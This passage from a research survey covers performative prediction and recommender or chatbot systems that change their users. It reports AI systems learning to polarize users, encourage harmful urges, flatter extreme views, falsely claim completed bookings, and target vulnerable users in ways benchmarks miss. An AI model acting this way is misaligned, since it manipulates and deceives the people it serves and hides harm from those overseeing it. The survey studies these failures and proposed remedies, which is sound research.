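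Comparison with the best fixed model is also a weak test when the world changes for reasons other than the model's influence. If interest in a topic climbs steadily for a year, every fixed model does badly, so a company can match the best of them and still be far out of date. Lee and Zrnic instead define versions of stability and optimality that follow the changing data, and work out when repeated retraining keeps up with the changes.

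The result extends to any number of companies. If each runs a no-regret algorithm on its own data, the record of their joint deployments is stable for every one of them. This result would cover the four news apps that failed the older condition.

### Stable predictions and what they do to people

A stable model or mixture has passed a comparison on data that it shaped itself. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that this can mean little, even for accuracy. In its example, a forecaster announces a probability p for an event, and the announcement changes the true probability to p + 0.01 if p is at most ½, and to p − 0.01 otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. But a forecaster who switches at random between ½ and a number just above it is right on average, and can pass any continuous test comparing forecasts with outcomes.

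That forecaster's squared loss is about 0.25, the worst available. Announcing 0 every time would make the true chance 0.01 and the loss 0.01. The randomizing forecaster looks like an honest observer of an unpredictable event, but announcing 0 would have made the event almost certain not to happen. Perdomo concludes that accurate forecasts of social events are always achievable but often undesirable.

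Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that their theorem has the same limit and leave open which conditions on the distribution map would give both stability and optimality.

Even when a stable model is also optimal, stability and optimality may not determine what happens to users. Suppose that 10% of the news app's users click on a sensational story when the model predicts a chance below ½. When it predicts ½ or more, the app puts such stories at the top, readers acquire a taste for them, and 90% click. A model that starts below ½ settles at 0.1 after one retraining, and a model that starts at ½ or above settles at 0.9. Both resulting models are stable, and both are optimal because their squared loss of 0.09 is the lowest possible. Whether 10% or 90% of users end up clicking on sensational stories therefore depends on the first model the company deploys.

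This can't happen under the 2020 theorem, where weak influence guarantees a single stable model. Strong influence allows several stable models with different effects on people, and there may be no reason to prefer one over another based on the loss alone.

### A signal that the model does not touch

Hardt obtains convergence to a single model by making an assumption about the outcome. In his main case, the average outcome for an item is

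αf* + βh

Here h is the deployed model's prediction for the item, and f* is a *stable signal*, a part of the outcome that the model doesn't affect, such as the quality of a video. The number α is the strength of the signal, and β is the strength of the model's influence. This β is unrelated to the smoothness constant in the earlier theorem. Deployment may also change how often each kind of item or viewer appears in the data, as long as no kind disappears.

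Each refit minimizes the squared error plus a penalty, δ times the square of the prediction. If the average outcome for an item is m, the best prediction under this penalty is m/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore follows

fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ)

Retraining converges to αf*/(1 + δ − β) whenever |β| is below 1 + δ, because each round multiplies the distance from that limit by β/(1 + δ). The company chooses δ, so it can make retraining converge under any strength of influence, provided it knows a rough upper bound on |β|.

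Suppose α = 0.2 and β = 3, so predicting one more minute of watching causes three more minutes. Quality and watch time are both measured relative to an average video, so negative numbers mean below average. Without a penalty, predictions that start at 0 go to 0.2f*, 0.8f*, 2.6f* and 8f*, and keep growing. With a penalty of δ = 6, they go to about 0.029f*, 0.041f* and 0.046f*, and approach 0.05f*.

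An unpenalized stable model also exists, at αf*/(1 − β) = −0.1f*. Because of the minus sign, it ranks videos in reverse order of quality, yet its predictions come true. The platform buries the good videos, which reduces their watching by 0.3f*, while their quality adds only 0.2f*. The result is −0.1f*, as predicted. Unpenalized retraining wouldn't reach this point unless it started there, because each round triples the distance from it.

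The penalized limit of 0.05f* ranks the good videos first, but people watch 0.2f* + 0.15f* = 0.35f*, seven times what the model predicts. The model is therefore not performatively stable for the original squared loss. Retraining settles here only while the company keeps applying the penalty. Without it, the next refit would give 0.35f*, the one after that 1.25f*, and the predictions would again grow without limit.

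Hardt states that retraining finds the direction of the stable signal but not its level, so it preserves the ranking of items but not the absolute numbers. He also gives a formula for converting the penalized limit into the unpenalized stable model. In this example the conversion multiplies every prediction by −2, so a platform that used the result to rank its videos would reverse their order.

Anagnostides and colleagues warn that adding a stronger penalty to force convergence can eliminate the meaningful stable models. In Hardt's example, the penalty eliminates a model that few people would want, but there is no general reason to expect the eliminated models to be unwanted.

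A platform that needs only a ranking can drop the penalty and instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each refit. Hardt proves that the predictions then turn towards f* under any positive influence, unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. This can be slow. His bound on the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and f* is multiplied by β/(α + β) each round, which is about 0.94 in the example, so the bound takes 11 rounds to halve.

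The ranking by quality can fail when the model influences some items more than others. Suppose a documentary has quality 1 and an influence of β = 1, while a sensational clip has quality 0.8 and β = 4, because people click on almost anything sensational that the platform displays prominently. With α and δ as before, the limits are 0.2/6 = 0.033 for the documentary and 0.16/3 = 0.053 for the clip. Retraining converges, but it ranks the clip above the better documentary. Hardt derives the formula used here and notes that the unpenalized stable point need not be a multiple of f* in such cases. His conclusion that rankings by quality survive is therefore safe only if the influence is the same, or nearly the same, for every item.

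### Language models trained on generated text

The same reasoning applies to a language model that trains partly on text from its predecessors. Let P* be the distribution of human text, Pₜ the distribution of the current model's output, and λ the share of generated text in the next training set. If each model reproduces its training distribution exactly, then

Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ

Human text serves as the stable signal. When 90% of the training text is generated, each round removes a tenth of the remaining difference between the model and human text, so 22 rounds reduce it to about a tenth of its original size. The difference still approaches zero if the share of human text shrinks over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity over all rounds. If the company uses no human text, the model does not change.

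Keeping old data makes this much slower. Suppose the company never discards anything and adds nine units of generated text for each unit of human text. The difference then shrinks only in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds. Reducing it to a tenth would take on the order of ten billion rounds. The slowness matters only if the first model differed from human text.

The assumption that each model copies its training distribution exactly is a strong one. With finite samples, rare expressions can disappear from the generated text and then from the next model, which is part of what researchers call *model collapse*. Hardt's calculation assumes no sampling error, so it can't by itself rule this out.

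### When the signal itself changes

In both applications, the result depends on part of the data being unaffected by the model. This is plausible for the quality of a video. It is less plausible for human text if people who talk to chatbots begin to write like them, because newly collected human text would then be influenced by the model too. When a recommender changes what people enjoy, the dispute is over whether any part of the data remains unaffected.

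Hardt allows the signal to vary over time, and retraining settles if the signal does. But to prove that the effect of the starting point fades, he compares two models that face the same sequence of signals. If an app's stories change its readers' tastes, two apps that begin with different models will face different signals, and the proof no longer shows that they end up with the same model.

Suppose a year of heavy promotion permanently raises αf*, the part of readers' interest in sensational stories that doesn't depend on the current model, from 0.2 to 0.4. With β = 3 and δ = 6, the limit of retraining doubles from 0.05 to 0.1. Retraining converges just as quickly as before, and an engineer who estimates the signal from the new data will find 0.4. Hardt's equation counts the extra 0.2 as part of the stable signal, although the app's earlier models caused it.

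## The case that systems gain by changing their users

Retraining reacts to changes that earlier models caused. A company could also choose a model because of the changes it will cause. For the news app, the two methods lead to different models.

When the app predicts θ, a share 0.4 + 0.5θ of its users click. The squared error is (1 − θ)² for each user who clicks and θ² for each user who doesn't, so the performative risk is

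(0.4 + 0.5θ)(1 − θ)² + (0.6 − 0.5θ)θ² = 0.4 − 0.3θ

Retraining settles at θ = 0.8, where the risk is 0.16. The lowest risk is 0.10, at θ = 1, where 90% of users click and the model is wrong only about the 10% who don't. This optimal model makes users more extreme because extreme users are easier to predict. Even a forecast that states the click chance p exactly has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½ and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

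If the app had no influence, 40% of users would click and the lowest possible prediction error would be 0.24. The app therefore has an *influence incentive*, meaning it scores better by changing its users than by not influencing them.

### Predicting people and steering them

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes two ways a company can choose a model. In *ex-ante optimization*, the company picks the model that best fits the data it already has, as it does in each round of retraining. In *ex-post optimization*, it picks the performatively optimal model, which is the one that performs best once people have responded to it. To find that model, the company needs randomized experiments, A/B tests or an explicit model of how people respond.

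Suppose the app has settled on a prediction of 0.8 and its engineers are considering changing it to 1. On existing data, where 80% of users click, the new prediction's error is 0.20, which is worse than the current 0.16, so ex-ante optimization rejects it. If the engineers deploy it and wait for users to respond, its error falls to 0.10, so ex-post optimization accepts it.

Steering can also push people apart. Suppose the app makes separate predictions for two readers who, without any promotion, would click on 20% and 30% of sensational stories. Each is as easily influenced as before, so their click rates are 0.2 + 0.5θ and 0.3 + 0.5θ. Retraining settles at click rates of 40% and 60%. But the performative risk is 0.2 + 0.1θ for the first reader and 0.3 − 0.1θ for the second, so the optimal predictions are 0 and 1. The first reader then clicks 20% of the time and the second 80%. The gap between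 them grows from 10 points to 60, although the app only minimizes its prediction error. An app that maximized clicks instead would predict 1 for both readers, who would then click 70% and 80% of the time.

The gain from steering depends on how much the company can change people. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's *performative power* P as the largest average change in participants' data that any action open to the firm could cause. If the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit, then

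PR(ex-ante model) ≤ PR(ex-post model) + 4LP

In the click example L is 1, so if no available model could change the behaviour of more than 1% of users, steering could reduce the error by at most 0.04. For the app as described, the bound is useless because moving the prediction from 0.8 to 0 would change at least 40% of users' clicks. That makes the bound at least 1.6, and squared error here never exceeds 1.

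Competition can weaken each firm's incentive to steer users without weakening the firms' combined influence on them. Hardt and colleagues consider many firms that have the same loss and share users evenly. As the number of firms grows, each one's power over users shrinks, and in a symmetric equilibrium their common model approaches a performatively stable one. If the firms colluded, they would choose the performatively optimal model. A large number of competing news apps would predict about 0.8, while a cartel would predict 1. No single competing app gains much by steering, but together the apps still raise the click rate from 40% to 80%.

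### Incentives that training hides or reveals

An incentive can exist without a system learning to act on it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would acquire that behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. A recommender trained only to predict the next click may have a strong incentive to drive away unpredictable users, but the incentive stays hidden because training never connects a recommendation with its effect on who uses the system later.

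They built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to find out which training methods reveal such an incentive. In each, the learner can raise its future score by changing its environment, but doing so lowers its present score. A learner passes the test if it doesn't make the change.

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes the expected squared error in the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes all the unavoidable error on the other number next round. Ordinary training should still lead the learner to predict zero, because each update is based only on the current error.

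The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by ½ in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −½. The designers want a *myopic* agent, one that maximizes only its immediate reward, so defecting is the correct behaviour. Cooperating would mean that the agent had learned to give up immediate reward to improve its future environment, as a recommender might do to make its users more predictable.

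Learners passed both tests almost every time under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still updated itself on its immediate loss or reward, but with large populations and short intervals, learners often failed the tests. Learners that had improved their environment earlier scored better when compared, so the selection step copied them.

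Learners also failed when they were compared after every round, so selection over a longer period isn't the only cause. An agent's current move tends to match its previous one, so cooperating agents score well because they are more often in the favourable state that cooperation creates. Even without a population, the same correlation can mislead Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learning agent that gave no weight to future rewards ended up cooperating most of the time. This required starting the agent with a memory of one bad result from defecting. Without that memory, the agent always learned to defect.

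### The recommendation simulation

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a user will click on and puts one at the top of the page. Users then become more interested in the topic they were shown, and those who like what they see use the service more often. Each showing raises interest in the topic by 0.003 before rescaling, and raises loyalty, which determines how often the user returns, by 0.03 times the user's interest.

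The experiment compared 20 recommenders trained separately with 20 under population-based training, which selected them for accuracy every ten steps. Over 20 trials, selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the audience.

The simulation's designers built in user drift, so the experiment can only measure how much selection adds to it. An accurate recommender also shows people their favourite topic more often, which strengthens their interest in it even without selection for influence. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders with and without selection at equal accuracy. Selection was associated with more drift above about 60% accuracy and with less drift at low accuracy. They infer that only fairly capable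 recommenders can exploit the incentive. The pattern held as long as the initial user types were about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests.

This matters for companies that use A/B tests to decide which version to keep. Even if each version was trained only on past clicks, choosing the one that did best with live users is also a selection step, and it can favour versions that make users more predictable without any engineer intending it. In the click example, a test between predictions of 0.8 and 1 would favour 1, provided the test ran long enough for each group of users to respond to its own version.

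### Why swapping environments failed

If a learner gains by improving its own environment, one remedy is to give that benefit to another learner. Krueger and colleagues call this *context swapping*. It runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates leaves a good state for the next learner, which raises that learner's score instead of its own.

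In the unit tests, this prevented the Q-learning agents from ever settling on cooperation. It also reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

In the recommendation simulation, adding context swapping to population-based training had no significant effect on how fast or how far users drifted. Krueger and colleagues suggest that context swapping doesn't suit this environment because its copies start with identical users but diverge, so the best recommendation in one copy may be a bad one in another.

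Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation with 100 random seeds. They found that context swapping slowed learning at first, which kept drift low. But training on varied environments eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and users then drifted more, so the method would have looked worse if the earlier, short experiment had run longer. Learners also return to each copy after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

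### Preferences that follow recommendations

In that simulation, people become more interested in anything they are shown. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a model in which people can also turn against what they see. It represents a user's preferences by a vector p and each item by a vector q, all of length 1. The user's liking for an item is their inner product p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After the user sees the item, the preference vector becomes

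p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to length 1, where η sets how strongly each recommendation affects the user. If the user likes the item, p moves towards it. If the user dislikes it, p moves away.

Showing the same item repeatedly then brings anyone who liked it at all to like it completely. The tangent of the angle between p and q shrinks by a factor of 1 + η with each showing. If a reader's liking for crime stories starts at 0.1 and η is 0.1, that liking exceeds 0.9 after 32 showings. A reader who started at −0.1 would by then be below −0.9.

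A recommender in this model can earn nearly perfect ratings without learning what a person likes best. It only has to find something they don't dislike and keep showing it. Its *regret*, here the shortfall from a perfect rating summed over all steps, stays below a constant however long it runs. Choosing the best initial match lowers that constant but does not change the eventual rating. A platform that saw ratings rise towards the maximum could not tell from them whether it had found its users' tastes or changed them.

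Even when a system gives each user the available item closest to their tastes, users who start with somewhat different tastes but share a closest item end up with the same tastes. Dean and Morgenstern call this *mode collapse*. It removes variety within each group, though it need not divide the population into two hostile camps.

They then reward the recommender instead for keeping a user's preferences close to where they began. Repeatedly showing the item nearest the user's initial preferences fails unless it matches them exactly, because the user drifts towards it. A random mixture can work because the pulls of different items cancel out. If two items lie 30 degrees from the initial preferences, one on each side, and the recommender shows each half the time, the average pull is strongest along the original direction. If the items were more than 45 degrees away, the same mixture would pull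 the user away from that direction.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that a suitable mixture of items keeps preferences nearly stationary with high probability. The result requires a rich enough set of items and users who become less impressionable over time. If impressionability (η) stays constant, each recommendation keeps shifting the user's preferences slightly, so they never settle. The recommender must also know the user's initial preferences or infer them from ratings, but asking for a rating means showing an item, which already changes the preferences.

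The update rule is an assumption about people, taken from models of opinion polarization. Dean and Morgenstern note evidence of the opposite effect, in which users tire of very similar content. If boredom dominates, repeating a liked item would lower its ratings, so a recommender could no longer succeed by repetition. The reward for stationary preferences counts any change as a loss, including changes that would have happened without the system.

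### User tampering

A recommender that learns to plan ahead can do more than repeat items a user liked. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) consider recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which means they learn from rewards which sequences of actions work best. They call it *user tampering* when such a system manipulates a user's opinions through its recommendations as part of a policy to maximize long-term engagement.

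Their argument begins with the fact that the system can't observe why a user clicks. In their example, Alice and Bob both click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob noticed his friends in the photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Any realistic causal model therefore needs a variable for the user's hidden interests and opinions.

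Once the model includes that variable, it contains a path from a recommendation to the user's opinions, and from those opinions to later clicks and rewards. A system that maximizes total reward can therefore gain reward by changing the user's opinions. It doesn't need to represent opinions explicitly, because it can learn by trial and error that certain early recommendations lead to more clicks later.

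In a simulation of political content, Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a Q-learning recommender consistently learned to polarize users with early recommendations so that they would more reliably click on later ones that matched their new opinions. The incentive to do this was explicit because the training objective included future clicks. How far ahead a system plans therefore affects which incentives it can learn. The simulation is much smaller than a real platform, and its designers programmed the users to respond to polarizing content. It shows that a standard algorithm finds this strategy if people respond this way, but not how many people do.

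### Assistants trained on users' ratings

Chatbots raise the same issue when a company trains them on ratings from the people they talk to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. Training then made responses like the approved ones more likely and responses like the rejected ones less likely. The updated model held another round of conversations, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

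The experiment had four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared in all of them within a few rounds of training:

- Users described an urge, such as drug use or violence, and rated the chatbot well if it supported them. It learned to encourage the urge.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to say that it had made the booking, or to talk them out of the trip.
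- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made them much more likely to go ahead.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their views. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the views were.

Only some of this involves changing users. A chatbot that encourages a drug user's existing urge exploits a weakness in the feedback, and the simulated conversation in that setting ends after one reply, so there are no later ratings to influence. The third setting comes closest to an influence incentive. Users who chose the harmful action had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so the chatbot gained by changing what they did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, but argue that a few real users might respond this way and that a chatbot could learn to identify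 them.

They tested such targeting in the first setting by making only 2% of users reward harmful support. The chatbot learned to use cues in each user's background to give harmful advice to those users and appropriate advice to the rest. Because so few people are affected, averages barely reflect the harm. Suppose an approval test like the news app's, with 10,000 users and a 5% limit, found that 2% of users received harmful advice. Adding the margin of 1.2 points would give 3.2%, so the update would pass even if the chatbot harmed every vulnerable user.

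Standard benchmarks were no better at catching the problem. Training on exploitable feedback often left scores for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and in the 2% case they did not differ from the original model's. Mixing in safety training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when such data made up 75% of the total. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

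Larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour, so the behaviour wasn't limited to one model. But no real person took part, and most of the conversations lasted one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten turns, the training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly. The experiment therefore offers little evidence about how a user might change slowly over weeks of conversation.

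In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) describe a growing body of research that considers simulated users a promising way to optimize language models. If companies adopt the practice, a simulated user's weaknesses could shape a chatbot before any real user has rated it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found a related problem that doesn't depend on users' ratings. Tuning models for a warmer tone raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by about 11 points when the user's message stated a belief. So if a chatbot agrees with users too readily, the company can't assume that it learned this from their ratings.

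### Retraining does not look for the optimum

A company that only retrains its model is not searching for the most profitable way to change people because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, retraining leads to a stable model, not necessarily an optimal one. In the click example, retraining even undoes deliberate steering, bringing the prediction back to 0.8 if the engineers set it to 1.

This is a good reply to the claim that every retrained recommender will push its users to extremes, but a retrained system can still gain from its influence. At 0.8 the app's error is 0.16, compared with 0.24 for the best prediction if it had no influence. Retraining has achieved more than half of the possible reduction from 0.24 to 0.10, although no step aimed to change anyone. Retraining can also leave the company worse off. With the strongly influenced coin described earlier, it settled on the model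 with the highest performative risk.

Besides refitting models, companies choose what data to collect, which objective to use and which version to keep, often after experiments on live users. Through those choices, a company can search for the optimum even if the fitting procedure doesn't. Krueger and colleagues similarly argue that a learning algorithm's incentive may stay hidden only because of some detail of the training process, and that an engineer who doesn't know this may reveal it with a seemingly harmless change.

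### Removing the incentive without forbidding the change

Farquhar and colleagues propose changing the objective so that a system gains nothing by influencing users. They divide the world into ordinary state and *delicate state*. State is delicate if it is hard to specify what would be good for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers might be unable to say which beliefs a recommender should promote, but still not want it to gain from changing them.

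Their *path-specific objective* counts an action's effect on the reward only along causal paths that don't pass through the delicate state. The designers score an action by the reward it would earn if the delicate state developed as it would under some default action. An action that changes the user's beliefs then earns no credit for the clicks that the new beliefs would bring.

An agent fetching an ice cream illustrates how a path-specific objective works. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short one earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent pushes the person and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the designers calculate every reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing brings no benefit and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for another reason,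 the agent does take the short path. It therefore responds to changes in the delicate state, which here is the person's position, but has no reason to cause them.

A path-specific objective gives the system no reason to change people's preferences or to prevent them from changing. By contrast, rewarding a recommender for stationary preferences, as Dean and Morgenstern do, or penalizing estimated shifts in preferences gives the system a reason to keep those preferences fixed.

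The result depends heavily on the choice of default. Suppose the news app affects clicks only by changing readers' tastes, and its engineers treat those tastes as delicate. If the default is a prediction of 0, they evaluate every model as if 40% of readers clicked, and the best prediction is 0.4. If they hold tastes fixed at their current level before each update, the calculation is the same as ordinary retraining. The app then has no incentive to change readers at any single update, but its prediction still ends up at 0.8.

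The better default still changes readers, though less than retraining would. When the app deploys the prediction of 0.4, readers respond as before and 60% of them click. The model is now badly calibrated, with an error of 0.28 instead of the 0.16 that retraining would reach.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same limit when they applied their method to the recommendation simulation. They tried three defaults: a random recommender, a simple rule for how interests develop, and users' initial interests. All three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time, but none stopped it. Even a random recommender causes some drift, because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see. An accurate one causes more because it shows them the same topics repeatedly.

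The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, by which they mean that side effects of actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves under many competing influences. But they also describe a case where this fails because the content a person finds most interesting would also radicalize them. A recommender with no incentive to radicalize anyone would then do so by showing people what interests them.

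The method is also difficult to apply outside a simulation. Designers need a causal model of how recommendations affect people and a way to observe beliefs or preferences. They must also decide which parts of a person's life to treat as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't determine the path-specific effects, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the change in beliefs. A company would have to make further assumptions about how that person would have developed under the default.

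## The case that safety depends on whose preferences count

Even if a company knew exactly how its system would change each user, it would still have to decide whether the change was good for them, and a user may judge the change differently before and after it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food. Training the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction could teach it to soothe her worries about health, if that pleases her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice would end up content, but she might have found this outcome horrifying at the start.

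### A decision process in which the judge can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and the function that assigns rewards never changes. Carroll and colleagues define a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, in which that function can change too. It has five parts:

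- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, covering whatever affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads from world state s and cognitive state θ to s′ and θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step

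They call a person in a particular cognitive state a *self*. Each self can judge any step, including steps that happen while the person is a different self. The distribution map, by contrast, leaves open who should judge the result.

Let U_θ(π) be the total reward that self θ would expect to give to policy π over a *horizon* of H steps. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy maximizes U_θ for every self θ.

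Their main example is Bob. At each step, a system either shows Bob conspiracy theories, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his original self. The two selves give these rewards:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob never wants to see this content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but Conspiracist Bob always wants to see it. No policy is best for both, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

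The difficulty lies in choosing a rule for scoring a complete history, not in the computation. Carroll and colleagues prove that once somebody has chosen any such rule, the process becomes an ordinary one again, which standard methods can in principle solve.

### How far ahead the system plans

An obvious rule is to score each step by the preferences the person has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call the sum of these scores *real-time reward*. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time come close to maximizing this sum, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

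If Bob starts as his original self, doing nothing for H steps earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 for the first step and 100 for each later one:

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Influence yields more in total than doing nothing when the horizon is at least three steps. It yields 110 less in the first step and 90 more in each step after that.

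Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for processes with finitely many states and actions, no randomness, and two selves, where the person can't change back. Let *a* be the average real-time reward per step that some policy earns in the long run after changing the person, and let *b* be the highest long-run average available without ever changing them. If

*a* − *b* > ε for some ε > 0

then, for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximizes real-time reward changes the person. Reaching the new self costs a fixed amount, while the advantage afterwards keeps growing with the number of steps. Bob's case falls slightly outside the theorem because doing nothing changes him back, but the arithmetic works the same way.

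A short horizon can also cause harm, as with clickbait. Suppose a trusting reader gives a reward of 10 for a proper news story and 12 for a clickbait headline, but after seeing one such headline, the reader gives only 4 for anything the app shows. A system that looks one step ahead picks clickbait, while one that looks two steps ahead and replans after each step always picks news, because clickbait would reduce the next reward by more than it adds now. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But if the system's plan accounts for when the interaction will end, showing clickbait at the last step still increases its reward.

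Shortening the horizon can therefore rule out influence that takes many steps, since training never rewards it, but not influence that is rewarded immediately. Lengthening it can reveal delayed harm, but only if that harm eventually lowers the reward. In Bob's case it never does, because Bob is satisfied once he is a conspiracist. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal for horizons from 6 to 15 but not for shorter or longer ones. A real platform can influence people in many ways, so a longer horizon that discourages clickbait may also encourage the platform to build addictive habits.

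It can be hard to tell what horizon a system has. Suppose a platform always recommends the video with the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session, then retrains its predictor on the results. The system never explicitly plans ahead, but repeating this cycle amounts to a standard reinforcement-learning method called policy improvement. With accurate predictions and a stable environment, it converges to the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session. Retraining on a long-term outcome can therefore amount to a search for the best way to steer users, while retraining on an immediate outcome does not.

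### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table below, r(θ, t) is the reward that self θ gives to step t. The person is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end. Under each objective, the system maximizes the expected value of the total shown, which runs over all H steps unless noted otherwise.

| Objective | Formula | Motivating idea | How it can fail |
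|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | The system gains by creating selves who give high rewards |
| Final reward | Σ r(θ_H, t) | People judge best in hindsight | Earlier selves have no say, so converting Bob pays even with a horizon of 1 |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | There is no point in changing the judge if later selves don't count | It can lock in the first self's preferences or make later selves miserable |
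| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) r(θ, t) | The selves who would have existed without the system should judge | It can still reward influence, and gives no credit for helping people improve on those selves |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies under which selves develop as under inaction | Forbid influence, then please the current self | It may permit little except inaction |
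| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the current step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change people | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t) for a chosen self θ* | One self, such as a better-informed one, is right | Somebody must choose θ*, and pleasing θ* may mean changing the person into someone else |
| ParetoUD | U_θ(π) ≥ U_θ(inaction) for every θ, with no other such policy at least as good for every self and better for one | Harm no possible self | Often only inaction qualifies |

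Under simplifying assumptions, they match these objectives to existing methods. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of complete responses resembles final reward, because a response can persuade the rater before they rate it. They say performative prediction covers only the myopic objective, since it usually models a firm that optimizes one step at a time.

Maximizing real-time reward can even go against the preferences of all of a person's selves. In one example, the original self gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while the changed self gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Both prefer inaction, but the changed self gives higher rewards for everything. Over two steps, influencing the person first and then doing nothing therefore earns 25, while doing nothing both times earns 10.

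Adding up rewards across Bob's different selves makes sense only if the rewards share a common scale, and the selves can't be relied on to provide one. A defender of real-time reward might object that if Bob would truly hate to become a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should grow with the number of steps he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues answer that conspiracist Bob could then raise his own numbers in response, and the escalation would never end.

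### Locking people in and driving them away

Initial reward can lock a person into his existing preferences, though it looks safe because the system can't change the preferences used to evaluate it. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company learns what he wants. The best policy is then to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he happened to lose interest, the system would draw him back in, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Periodically relearning his preferences may not help, because if he still believes conspiracy theories, he will ask for the same content again.

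They also describe a cooking video game in which a player starts out caring only about delivering plates but comes to enjoy handling onions by doing it. A robot partner that maximized the player's initial reward would block them from putting an onion in a pot, even when adding it would improve their score.

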